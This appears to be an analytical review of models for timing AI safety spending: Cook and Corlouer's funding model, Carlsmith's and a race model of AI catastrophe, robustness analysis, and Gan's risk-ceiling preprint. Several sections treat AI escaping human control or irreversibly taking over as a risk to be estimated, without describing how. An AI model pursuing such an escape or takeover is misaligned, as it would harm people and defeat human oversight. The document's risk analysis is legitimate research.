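The value of k for safety research may also be much lower than the speedup in programming, which is therefore weak evidence about k. If researchers spend half their time programming and half judging what the results mean, a tool that makes programming ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. Much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, consists of judging whether a system really behaves as intended.

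AI assistance can also reverse the conclusion of Cotton-Barratt's first model, which depends on the later problem receiving ten times as much work as the early one. Suppose that people do 10 units of work before an early arrival and 100 before a later one, and that AI systems add 35 units shortly before the deadline in both cases. The totals are then 45 and 135, so the later problem receives only three times as much work. The model now gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3 = 0.99, and any larger contribution from AI systems favours the later scenario. The early scenario had the advantage because less time meant less work, but with automated research the amount of work depends less on the time available.

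### A chain of events or a race

A model's structure also affects its estimate of how large the risk is. An entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, argues that people who study AI risk closely examine the parameters in each other's models but mostly overlook the structure. Its author, who has taught model building in health economics, searched three forums where these people publish and found only one fully specified model, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2021.

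Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six events that must all happen for a catastrophe. As the essay notes, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that one could equally well list the things that must all go right. If each list has six events with a probability of 80% each, the first approach gives a 26% chance of catastrophe, while the second gives a 26% chance of safety and therefore a 74% chance of catastrophe.

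The essay changes a different part of the structure by adding dates. A product of probabilities has no dates, so it cannot allow for researchers solving the alignment problem before the catastrophe happens. The essay instead models a race between a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, unrelated catastrophes, and a solution to alignment. The dates came from the author's 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. The median dates were 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution, so a calculation that uses only medians always has the solution arrive slightly too late. But about a fifth of the responses put the solution first. Running the race thousands of times with dates from the survey reduced the estimated chance of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third.

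The chance of an AI catastrophe had to fall once the model included other events that could happen first, so the fall itself only restates the model's new structure. The size of the fall is a real result, because it depends on how much the survey dates overlap. Humanity's total risk fell by less than a third, since other disasters such as nuclear war made up some of the difference.

The author does not claim that the race model is better in general. It assumes that researchers solve alignment in a single step and that they are limited by time, not money or skill. In a rougher variant, researchers can also make AI safe by inventing a reliable test for dangerous systems early enough, which lowers the risk further. Unlike Carlsmith's product of probabilities, the race model can be used to estimate how the risk depends on when AI is invented. Moving that date from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves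 the risk in the model, because researchers have longer to find a solution.

### Whether agreement between models is evidence

If nobody knows which structure is right, modellers can build several models with different structures and rely on the conclusions they share. Cook and Corlouer appeal to a shared conclusion when they report that two distinct models support a higher spending rate. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis, and they disagree about whether it provides evidence.

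Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend robustness analysis in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They separate a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causes the modeller thinks are at work, from its tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics solvable. A result that holds under several different tractability assumptions is less likely to depend on any one of them.

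Their example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. In the model, industry gathers when large-scale production is cheaper, firms have strong market power and transport costs are low. To simplify the mathematics, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced this with a transport cost that rises in a straight line and used a different formula for consumer demand, and industry still gathered under the same conditions.

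Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, answer that robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. One of their cases is the ecological prediction that a poison which harms both predators and prey will leave more prey relative to predators. If ecologists try this and see the predicted effect, the experiment is a reason to believe the prediction, and the agreement of many models does not help confirm it. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also object that some false assumptions always remain, and that models which share a framework are rarely independent.

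Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, accept that agreement between models is no substitute for data. They claim that people can use a model to transfer confidence from its assumptions to its conclusion, and that this is more reliable when the conclusion does not depend on assumptions known to be false. This works only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. They think that requiring modellers to remove every false assumption would rule out all models. They also accept that one modeller's standard toolbox cannot supply independent evidence, and they rely on rival modellers, who have an incentive to show that a result is fragile. They concede that no amount of agreement will help if a whole field never questions its core assumptions.

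The argument has continued over what independence means. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the 2010 defence needs a kind of probabilistic independence that models cannot have. According to Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Harris objects that two models with the same core are not independent, because success with one is a reason to expect success with the other. Lehtinen finds this cogent but thinks it supports robustness analysis, since people would expect the second success only if the first had made them more confident in the core.

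Lehtinen also answers a newer objection, made by McLoone, Orzack and Sober in 2025, that a valid derivation is a tautology and so cannot rationally change anyone's beliefs. He replies that people do not already see everything their beliefs imply, which also defeats the broadest complaint about timing models. Modellers therefore learn something when they find that a result survives without an assumption they thought it needed. But Lehtinen adds that they learn only which assumptions produce the result, and gain no evidence that those assumptions are true.

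The agreement between Cook and Corlouer's two models is weak support even by the defenders' standards, because the same people built both and both treat funders as a group. The agreement suggests that the advice to spend more does not depend on dividing the money between research and influence, but it gives no reason to think the advice would hold for one funder among several.

Cotton-Barratt expected the true value to lie between the results of his two models. At the median estimates, that range is 0.66 to 3.3, but both ends assume logarithmic returns. If θ is 2, the same estimates give a range of 6.6 to 33, which does not overlap with the first.

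## Do the larger models find anything that was not put in?

Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 parameters that users can set, compared with six in Dickens's small AGI model. With so many assumptions acting together, a result is less likely to follow from any single one, but a surprising result is also harder to trace. It may come from the equations, a failure of the program that solves them, or an arbitrary choice of units.

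### How the model works

The funders start in 2022 with $4 billion. Each year they spend x million dollars on safety research and y million on influence over AI developers. The rest of the fund, M, grows at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The high starting rate reflects new donors as well as investment returns.

yearly change in M = r × M − x − y

A single number, R, stands for all the research that would help make AGI safe, including technical knowledge and skilled people:

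yearly change in R = x^0.3 × R^α − 0.03 × R

The exponent 0.3 gives spending diminishing returns within each year. If we ignore interest and decay, $10 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as $100 million in one year. Existing research makes new research cheaper if the parameter α is above 0 and more expensive if α is below 0. The default is 0, which removes the effect. The last term makes research lose 3% of its value each year as AI methods change.

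Influence, I, has a similar equation:

yearly change in I = y^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

Funders who already have influence gain more of it per dollar, but half of any influence disappears in under three years. The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys relative to 2015. It had fallen to 0.6 by 2022, and it eventually falls to 0.02 as more groups compete for developers' attention.

Preparedness, S, combines the two:

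S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

If research (R) is 16 and influence (I) is 4, preparedness is about 9.8. With the same research and no influence, it is 2.9, because research can only partly replace influence in this formula.

The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given time is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Few people could guess S₀, so users enter the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, and the program calculates S₀ from that.

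The funders choose the spending schedule that makes the following total as large as possible, where p(t) is the AI timeline:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−δt) dt

The integral multiplies the chance that AGI arrives at each date by the chance of success at that date, discounts the product for other catastrophes that could make the work useless, and adds up the results. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 10 or 30 years, and the chance of success is 30% at the earlier date and 60% at the later one. The total is 45% without discounting and about 29% with the default δ of 2% a year.

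No formula gives the best schedule, so the program searches numerically. Under the best schedule, the last dollar each year is equally valuable in research, influence or savings, since otherwise the funders could gain by moving it. The program looks for a schedule that meets this condition every year, starts from today's levels of money, research and influence, and uses up the money by the end of the period in 2100.

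When α is 0, spending on research should grow at (r − u)/0.7 a year, where u is the yearly rate at which a unit of research loses value by arriving later. The simplest spending model had the same rule, with δ in place of u and θ in place of 0.7. The user entered δ directly, but u has to be calculated because it depends on the timeline, the funders' position on the S-shaped curve and the schedule itself. The larger model can therefore at least produce results that nobody entered.

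### The recommended schedules

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three AI timelines and three levels of difficulty. In the easy, medium and hard cases, the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 was 25%, 10% and 4%, and the curve was less steep in the harder cases. The best schedules spent these average shares of the fund each year from 2022 to 2030, split about evenly between research and influence:

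| Median AGI date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6% or 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5%, 6.5% or 9% |

Some cells have several figures because the text is inconsistent about the hard cases. It gives 8% for 2040 and 5% for 2050 in one passage, 6% and 9% in another, and 6.5% for 2050 in a third. The first pair fits the rest of the table, where a later AGI date means slower spending, but under the second pair a later date means faster spending.

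The model also estimates how much the schedule matters. Compared with spending 4% of the fund every year, the best schedule raises U by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These gains are relative, so a 15% improvement would raise a 28% chance of success to about 32%. A very different schedule does not always bring a large gain. In the hard case with a 2030 median, the best schedule spends almost nine times as much as the 4% rule but raises U by only 12%.

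These rates are far above the 5% ceiling in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, even for similar timelines. This is probably partly because the funders in Cook and Corlouer's model, like those in Dickens's early draft, gain nothing from money left over after AGI. Cook and Corlouer list this as a limitation.

Their model can also reverse the usual advice that shorter timelines call for faster spending, which Dickens's essay never does. With a 2030 median, the funders should still save if the problem is very hard, the discount rate is only 0.5% and research can easily replace influence. With a 2050 median, they should spend quickly now if research is a poor replacement for influence, which is getting more expensive.

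### Which results were predictable

Some results follow from one assumption. Cook and Corlouer tried discount rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5%, and found that higher rates favor spending sooner. This restates the assumption, because a higher discount rate means that later results count for less.

The best schedule also spends something on research every year, unlike Dickens's schedule for a distant AGI, which spends nothing for fifty years. The exponent 0.3 is enough to explain this, because it makes the first dollar of each year extremely productive, so spending nothing in a year is always a mistake. Dickens's donors can buy any amount of research at once, so they lose nothing by waiting.

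Cook and Corlouer also found that funders should spend faster when returns diminish less. They describe this result as unsurprising, although the simplest spending model gives the opposite answer. Weaker diminishing returns mean a lower curvature θ, and an exponent of 0.3 corresponds to θ = 0.7. In the simplest model, with r = 5% and δ = 2%, the best share falls from 1.5% at θ = 0.85 to 0.7% at θ = 0.7, because funders lose less by concentrating their spending in later, richer years.

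The two models also differ on how the fund's growth affects spending. In the simplest model with θ below 1, faster growth is a reason to spend a smaller share now, but Cook and Corlouer found that it is a reason to spend a larger share.

Both reversals probably occur because the changes make the funders richer in effect, and richer funders spend faster in this model. Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.45, for example, more than doubles the research that $400 million a year buys. The test therefore changes both how fast returns diminish and how much the money achieves overall. The result does more than restate the model's assumptions, but it is weaker evidence about diminishing returns than it seems.

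### Why small funds should save

In the simplest model, the best share to spend does not depend on the fund's size. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a $400 million fund should spend a much smaller share each year than a $40 billion fund. They attribute this mainly to the S-shaped curve.

On a curve with its midpoint at a preparedness of 5 and a steepness of 1, raising preparedness from 1 to 2 adds about 0.03 to the chance of success, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds about 0.23. A small fund that spends everything now stays on the flat part of the curve, but if it grows first, it may reach the steep part.

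Suppose two funders start at a preparedness of 1, and AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after their money has doubled. The small funder can buy one unit of preparedness now or two units later. Buying now gives a 4.7% chance of success no matter when AGI arrives. Waiting gives 1.8% if AGI comes early and 11.9% if it comes late, an average of 6.9%, so the small funder should save. The large funder can buy five units now or ten later. Buying now gives a 73% chance of success and waiting gives an average of 51%, so the large funder should spend.

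The answer also depends on the timeline. The small funder should save unless the chance of an early AGI is above about 71%, and the large funder should save only if it is below about 27%. Between those figures, two funders with the same beliefs should do opposite things. Someone could accept the S-shaped curve without seeing this, so it is a real finding. But it depends on the curve, because if the value of spending were logarithmic, as in the simplest model at θ = 1, fund size would not affect the share.

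Cook and Corlouer's figures show that small sums help without first having to pass a threshold. Raising the starting fund from $4 million to $40 million increases U from 3.1% to 4.4%, or 0.36 percentage points for each extra $10 million. Between $400 million and $2 billion, each extra $10 million adds about 0.08 points, and just above $4 billion it adds about 0.04. A small fund should spend slowly, but it gets more from each dollar than a large one because diminishing returns to each year's spending outweigh the increasing returns at the bottom of the curve.

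### Why difficulty has opposite effects

The most interesting result in the table is that when safety is harder, funders should spend faster if AGI will probably arrive by 2030, but more slowly if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050. This holds whichever of the inconsistent figures is right, because all of them are well below the figures for the easy cases.

Cook and Corlouer call this interesting but don't explain it in detail. Their settings make the hard case much harder than you would expect from the starting chances. To reach a 50% chance of success, preparedness has to rise by about 5 units in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case, where the funders start far down the flat part of the curve.

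A small example gives the same reversal. Suppose work loses its value quickly, as influence does in the model, so that effort in one period is useless in the next. Funders start at a preparedness of 1 and divide four units of effort between an early and a late period. In the hard version, the midpoint of the curve is 5. Two units in each period give a 12% chance of success whenever AGI arrives, while putting all four in one period gives 50% in that period and 2% in the other, so concentrating the effort is better. In the easy version, the midpoint is 2. An even split gives 73% in both periods, while concentrating gives 95% in one and 27% in the other, so spreading the effort out is better.

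Where to concentrate effort then depends on the timeline. If the chance of early AGI is 60%, funders should put about 60% of their effort in the early period when the problem is easy, and all of it there when the problem is hard. If the chance is 40%, they should put about 40% there when the problem is easy and none when it is hard. Greater difficulty therefore shifts effort towards the more likely period.

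Few people would have guessed this rule, which depends on the curve, the timeline and the decay of influence together. The example also suggests that the reversal is not a numerical accident. But the rule assumes an S-shaped curve, where returns increase at first, and nobody knows whether AI safety has one. If each unit of preparedness helped less than the one before, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, funders would not have this reason to concentrate their effort when the problem is hard.

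### A warning before AGI arrives

The fire alarm, the model's optional last period of quick spending before AGI, makes success much more likely. U rises by 36% if funders can spend 10% of their money over six months, and by 56% if they can spend 20% over a year. With the alarm, the best schedule spends more beforehand, although one would expect the alarm to be a reason to save. Cook and Corlouer speculated that an alarm works like extra starting money.

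Cook has since written as if the effect went the other way. In November 2022, he added a version of the model with uncertain inputs and said that this version would probably favor faster spending without the alarm. In *Tristan Cook's Quick takes*, a thread he kept adding to, Cook (2021) listed great opportunities just before AGI as a reason to spend less now. In reply to Trammell's review, he wrote that the main results, which have no alarm, probably overstate the best spending rate if there will be many good opportunities after an alarm.

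The inputs can explain the difference. Cook and Corlouer assumed that money does little for research during an alarm. Their exponent for research spending falls from 0.3 to 0.05, so doubling the money speeds up research by only 3.5%. They also assumed that earlier research helps a lot. Its exponent is 0.3, so doubling the existing research speeds up new work by 23%. With these numbers, the best way to prepare for an alarm is to do research rather than save money. Someone who expects money to be very useful in the last months would enter different numbers and might well get the opposite advice.

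The surprising result therefore nearly restates two guesses about the alarm. It is also unreliable because of the mistake Trammell found in how the model values spending in this period. Cook accepts that this part of the model is faulty and says he has not calculated corrected results.

### Serial and parallel research

Research is highly parallel when many people can work on separate parts at once, and highly serial when progress depends on a few problems that few people can solve. Cook and Corlouer represented parallel research with α = 0.5 and serial research with α = −0.5. In both cases, the best spending schedule in their model was faster than with the default of α = 0. They found the serial result more surprising and planned to explore it later.

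It seems to support Ord's idea that research that must be done in stages has to start early, although the model has no stages with a minimum length. A negative α only makes research more expensive as it accumulates. The exponent 0.3 comes closest to Ord's idea, because it makes money spent in a hurry buy less than the same money spread over several years.

Another problem with the comparison is that it depends on the units used to measure research. Changing α alters how much research today's spending produces, as well as how research builds on itself. The model's default spending history implies that R is now about 25. At that value, setting α to −0.5 cuts the output of each year's spending to a fifth, and setting it to 0.5 multiplies the output by five. If Cook and Corlouer had measured research in units a hundred times larger, R would be 0.25, so setting α to −0.5 would double the output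 and setting it to 0.5 would halve it.

Advice to funders should not depend on the unit used to measure research. A fairer test would replace R^α with (R/R₀)^α, where R₀ is today's stock, so that research costs the same today in every run. If both extremes still raised spending, that would be a discovery about how research accumulates. Until someone runs this test, the increase in spending could equally be an artefact of changing the price of research.

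### Building capacity until after the likeliest date

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model replaces money with capacity, which includes skills, people, trust and funds. The community can let its capacity grow, or use some of it for work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. With median AGI dates of 2040 and 2050, the best schedule uses at most about 3% of capacity a year for a long time. The heaviest use begins only after the single most likely date for AGI.

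It can make sense for the funders to wait even after the yearly chance of AGI arriving has peaked. Suppose that chance peaks at 5% and is 4.5% the year after, while capacity grows by 20%. The funders can then do 1.2 times as much about a danger that is 0.9 times as likely. They should stop waiting when the yearly chance falls faster than capacity grows.

Dickens found a similar pattern independently when he applied his own model to labour. In a variant where 3% of researchers leave each year, the best schedule was to spend three decades only building capacity, then about 30% of the labour per decade on direct research from 2050 to 2080. He was not sure he had modelled this correctly.

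The agreement between different modellers is better evidence than the agreement between Cook and Corlouer's own two models. Those two models agree less than they suggest in their summary, since 3% of capacity is no higher than their estimate of the community's current spending rate, although capacity and money are not the same thing. But both teams assume that capacity can keep growing at 20% a year or more, and 20% growth multiplies capacity by 237 over thirty years. If the field cannot grow that much, the argument for waiting past the most likely date for AGI is much weaker. The low early rates in the alternate model also partly reflect its timeline, in which the probability of AGI starts at zero and stays low for the first few years.

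Bostrom (2026) models when to deploy superintelligence, rather than when to spend on safety. For many parameter settings, the best strategy is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He judges outcomes by how they affect particular people and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. That starting point already contains much of the case against a long delay, because people who would die during the delay lose their chance of a cure. But the brief pause is justified only if another year of safety work would reduce the risk by enough to make up for the deaths in that year. The length of the pause therefore depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk relative to how fast people die, and not on the ethical view alone.

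### Could the solver have missed the best schedule?

Cook and Corlouer warn that their program does not always find the best schedule. It searches for a schedule that no small change would improve, and with an S-shaped curve there may be several.

The hard version of the example with four units of effort shows how this can happen. If the chance of an early AGI is 60%, putting all the effort in the early period gives a 31% chance of success, and putting it all in the late period gives 21%. But moving a little effort from the late period to the early one makes the all-late schedule worse, because a small amount falls on the flat part of the curve and achieves almost nothing. A program that starts near the all-late schedule and tries only small changes will stay there.

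The curve behind the most interesting results therefore also makes them harder to trust. Each surprising result comes from comparing two runs of the program. If one run stops at an inferior schedule, the comparison can show an effect that the equations do not imply. Cook and Corlouer optimised further to reduce this risk, but they still describe their estimated gains over the 4% rule as lower bounds, partly because better schedules may exist.

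A sudden change in the advice can be correct, because two very different schedules can be almost equally good, and a small change in beliefs can decide between them. *How important are accurate AI timelines*, Cook's extension of the model, mentions that slightly more confidence in an early AGI can sometimes push the schedule strongly towards early spending. To tell a genuine switch from a failed search, someone would have to run the program from many different starting schedules and compare the results.

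A search over simple schedules is easier to check. In his November 2022 version, Cook treated nearly all the parameters as uncertain and looked for schedules that did well across many random combinations of them. The best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule spent about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. All these rates are higher than what funders were spending, which was at most 3%, but 8% is lower than most of the table's figures for the same years. Cook called these results preliminary because the calculation used few samples.

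## Can the inputs be checked?

Cook chose the default inputs for the larger model himself. He wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more", and that Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. For most of them, he also gave a range that he thought had a 90% chance of containing the right value.

These intervals are wide. Cook and Corlouer put the discount rate between 0.5% and 5% a year. A success in 2100 counts for 68% as much as one in 2022 at the lowest rate, and 2% as much at the highest. The exponent for research spending ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling a year's spending could increase the research it produces by between 7% and 52%.

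Wide intervals matter less if later evidence can narrow them. For some of the roughly 40 inputs it can, but others rest on judgment alone, and a few measure things that have no agreed unit:

| Input | Default | 90% interval | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $4,000 million | $1,000 to $15,000 million | Wealth estimates and grant records |
| Current growth of the fund | 20% a year | 5% to 40% | The same records a few years later |
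| AI timeline | Medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050 | None given | The arrival of AGI |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% | Mostly judgment about other catastrophes |
| Exponent for research spending | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Research output, given a way to count it |
| Yearly loss of research value | 3% | 1% to 20% | Judgment about which old work is still useful |
| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | 4%, 10% or 25% | None given | Nothing |

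### What happened to the money

On 6 October 2022, Cook added up the wealth of the main donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. He used *Forbes* estimates of $8.2 billion for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $17 billion for Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Other donors had about $7.1 billion, so Bankman-Fried held 53% of the $32.3 billion total. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published their results.

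Without that fortune, the total falls to $15,300 million. If AI safety money shrinks in proportion, it falls from $4,000 million to about $1,900 million. Cook and Corlouer had already included a similar loss in their table, where halving the starting money lowers the model's objective, the discounted chance of success, by 31%, from 0.317 to 0.219.

The bankruptcy also undermined the 20% growth rate, which Cook had based on an increase from $10,000 million in 2015 to $32,300 million in mid-2022. With $15,300 million as the final figure, growth comes to 6% or 7% a year. The table keeps growth at the default, so it understates the loss. In this model, the smaller fund and the slower growth both reduce the share the fund should spend each year.

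The values of both inputs, corrected for the bankruptcy, lie within Cook's 90% intervals, but his main results used only the default values. Separate intervals also don't show that one event could lower two inputs at once.

We cannot tell from grant records how much of this money was meant for AI safety. Cook wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent $157 million of about $1.5 billion on AI, which is 10%, and then assumed that the share for AI risk was roughly 15%. Elsewhere in the same appendix, he put its AI risk grants at $243.5 million, which would be 16%.

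The share of a funder's money assumed to be for AI affects the claim that funders spend too little. Open Philanthropy gave $80 million for AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8 billion. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of this was for AI, which makes the spending rate at most about 2.7%. If the right share was a tenth, the rate was 4.5%, close to the 5% minimum they recommend. If a donor has not decided how to divide its money, there is no correct share to check the assumption against.

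### What happened to the forecast

Cook also quoted the forecasting website Metaculus. In October 2022, its users collectively gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2072. In late July 2026, the median was October 2032 on what appears to be the same question, about the first general AI system. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with a median of August 2028, but it sets a lower standard, so comparing that date with 2040 would exaggerate the change.

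The two forecasts were made less than four years apart, but the median went from more than 17 years away to about six. For a funder choosing a schedule today, Cook and Corlouer's results for a 2030 median, which was eight years away when they wrote, are a closer match than their results for a 2040 median. In the medium case, they recommend spending 30% of the fund a year for the 2030 median and 12% for the 2040 median.

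The new median shows that forecasters changed their minds, but not that the old forecast was wrong. Only the arrival of AGI can test either forecast, and its absence tells us little for a long time. The model's curve with a 2040 median gives about a 91% chance of no AGI in the first four years, and the curve with a 2030 median gives about 84%, so four years without AGI would be unsurprising under either.

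People who agree on a forecast can still enter it into the program differently. The program fits a log-normal distribution to two points on the curve, but Metaculus supplied three. With time counted from 2022, the 2030 and 2040 points imply a 14% chance of AGI within five years, while the 2040 and 2072 points imply 20%. Cook noted that the choice of pair changes the distribution.

### Inputs that depend on judgment

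AGI did not arrive in 2022, so nobody can compare the model's chance of success for that year with an outcome. Even a later success would not help much, because Cook told users to give the chance only for worlds where effort affects how AGI goes, and observers may never learn whether they were in such a world.

When we cannot check a judgment directly, we can sometimes check the reasoning behind it. To estimate how fast research loses its value, Cook asked what fraction of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. He guessed between 1% and 30%, and spread the loss over 38 years instead of 28. Over 28 years, his guesses imply a loss of 4% to 16% a year. They do not support the default of 3%, which would leave 43% of the research useful, more than his highest guess. The default may still be reasonable, since other kinds of safety research may last longer.

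The exponent for research spending is easier to compare with evidence. An exponent of 0.3 implies that the most productive fifth of a year's spending yields about 60% of that year's research. With 0.1 the figure is 85%, and with 0.6 it is 38%. A funder could rank past grants by productivity and see which exponent fits best. Cook suggested using citations, researchers' estimated output, or the votes that posts receive on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

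All of these require someone to decide what counts as a unit of research. A heavily cited paper may do nothing to make AI safer, and a useful negative result may get no votes. Cook and Corlouer measured research in "quality-adjusted relevant effort units", which they called semi-arbitrary. Counting these units requires judging how much more an expert's hour is worth than a novice's, and which work to leave out because it is no longer useful.

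### A required minimum in place of a guess

A more meaningful unit would be how much research reduces the hazard of a catastrophe. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses it in his preprint on risk ceilings. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so he calculates how much it would have to remove for a regulator to keep two promises.

One promise is a limit on the hazard per month. The other is a deadline for AI to reach each level of capability, because a rival could overtake a developer that waits too long. Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The deadline allows up to 12 more, for a maximum of 30.

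Without safety research, the final system's hazard is 2.82 a month. A hazard is a rate, so it can be above 1; at this rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month is 94%. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety research must cut the hazard by a factor of about 57.

Gan measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the hazard. The developer needs to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes 5.8 halvings. At Gan's central estimate of how well safety research works, which he calls the "fitted productivity", each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research. All 5.8 then take 17.2 months, well within the 30 allowed. If research is less productive, the halvings take proportionally longer. Below 0.57 of the fitted productivity (17.2/30), they take more than 30 months, so no rule can keep both promises.

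The regulator therefore needs enough evidence to rule out productivity below the minimum, but doesn't need to know exactly how productive safety research is. Someone who believes that productivity is between 0.8 and 3 times the fitted value and someone who believes it is between 1 and 1.2 times can both pass this test, even though the first is much less certain.

Passing the test is not enough, because a developer that uses all its computing power for safety research never builds the final system. Gan describes a policy that builds it and keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer spends a year only on safety research, then repeats its original development path a year late. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the same development work needs an eighth of the total instead of half. Nearly all the rest can go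 to safety. Gan has not shown whether any policy works when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

The minimum is not very sensitive to errors in the hazard. If the true hazard of the final system were twice as high, the developer would need one more halving, which takes 2.9 months and raises the minimum from 0.57 to 0.67. Different assumptions about how safety research works can matter more:

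| Assumption about safety research | No rule works below | Gan's policy works from |
|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout, and nothing becomes obsolete | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Three times as productive by the end | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half the knowledge becomes obsolete as AI advances | 0.49 | 1.07 |

In the last row, Gan's policy fails at the fitted productivity. Between 0.49 and 1.07, a range that includes the central estimate, it is unknown whether the regulator can keep its promises. The required minimum is most useful when early safety research keeps its value, which is another input that nobody has measured.

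### Where the fitted productivity comes from

Gan took the main numbers in his scenario from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to control, and that it gave concrete numbers "for the sake of example".

In the example, the final stretch of development takes 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance could fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The example uses estimates of roughly 1% average risk per company per month, with three leading companies, and about a year for China to catch up if American development stopped.

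The example has no figure for the productivity of safety research. Gan inferred one by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Those chances correspond to total hazards of 1.386 and 0.511, so the total must fall to 37% of its original value. To achieve that in 12 months, research has to remove about 8% of later hazard every month. Gan's figure is 8.3%, because research must also make up for the danger during the pause. That rate is for research using the usual 5% of computing power; using all of it makes research 2.7 times as fast.

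The 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a number that Gan derived from an illustration. He writes that his numbers show what the example's judgments imply and are not estimates. His paper has not been peer reviewed. He used Anthropic's AI system Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, though he says he checked all its output.

The ceiling also depends on the fitted productivity. Gan set it at the level where one particular way of obeying it causes exactly 12 months of delay at that productivity. That level is about 1.6% per company per month. Using the AI Futures Project's 1% instead raises the minimum from 0.57 to about 0.64.

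Gan reports that the minimum stays at 0.57 if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%. As he explains, this follows from how he sets the ceiling. He lowers it in proportion each time, so the required cut is always 57-fold, and the unchanged result doesn't show that the minimum is robust to the chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 25% and the ceiling stayed where it was, the developer would need only a 12-fold cut, and the minimum would be about 0.35.

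The project's 1% is also less settled than it looks, because it depends on the length of the period. A 40% chance of takeover corresponds to a total hazard of 0.511. Divided among three companies over 18 months, that is 0.95% per company per month, which rounds to the project's 1%. But if a year of delay stretches the period to 30 months, the same 40% chance implies an average of only about 0.6%.

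Outside assessors could eventually supply better numbers. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several such groups the same access to AI companies that employees have, and averaging their risk estimates. It also notes that an existing risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains no quantitative risk estimates, which the project's proposed rules would require. The probability of a catastrophe that has not happened can't be calculated from past cases, so these estimates would still be judgments, but they would come from several groups with inside information.

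### When guesses look like knowledge

Climate economists have argued for years about whether a model with guessed inputs is worse than no model. Their integrated assessment models combine a simple climate model with an economic one. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide.

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks these models are close to useless for policy. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he points out that William Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon at around $20 a ton or less, while Nicholas Stern's analysis implied more than $200. Each would have come close to the other's answer by using the other's inputs. Pindyck argues that modellers can choose their inputs so freely that they can get "almost any result one desires".

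Much of the gap comes from the discount rate. Nordhaus tried to match market data and arrived at about 5.5% a year. On ethical grounds, Stern gave future people's welfare almost the same weight as ours, which implies a rate of about 2% if consumption per person grows at 2%. A century from now, $1,000 of damage is worth about $140 today at Stern's rate and about $5 at Nordhaus's. More climate data would not settle this, because Nordhaus and Stern disagree about whether the rate should come from markets or from ethics.

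Pindyck also objects that the equations for how warming harms the economy have no basis in theory or data, and that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most for the cost of carbon. A US government working group used three of the models to arrive at a cost of $21 a ton, later raised to $33. Pindyck worries that such precise-looking figures give policymakers an illusion of knowledge.

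He credits Nordhaus's early work with helping economists understand the basic mechanisms, even those who found parts of it too simple. But he objects to later models that grew larger without explaining more, and that people used mainly to produce numbers. He does not think the harm from carbon is small, and he wants policy to take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously.

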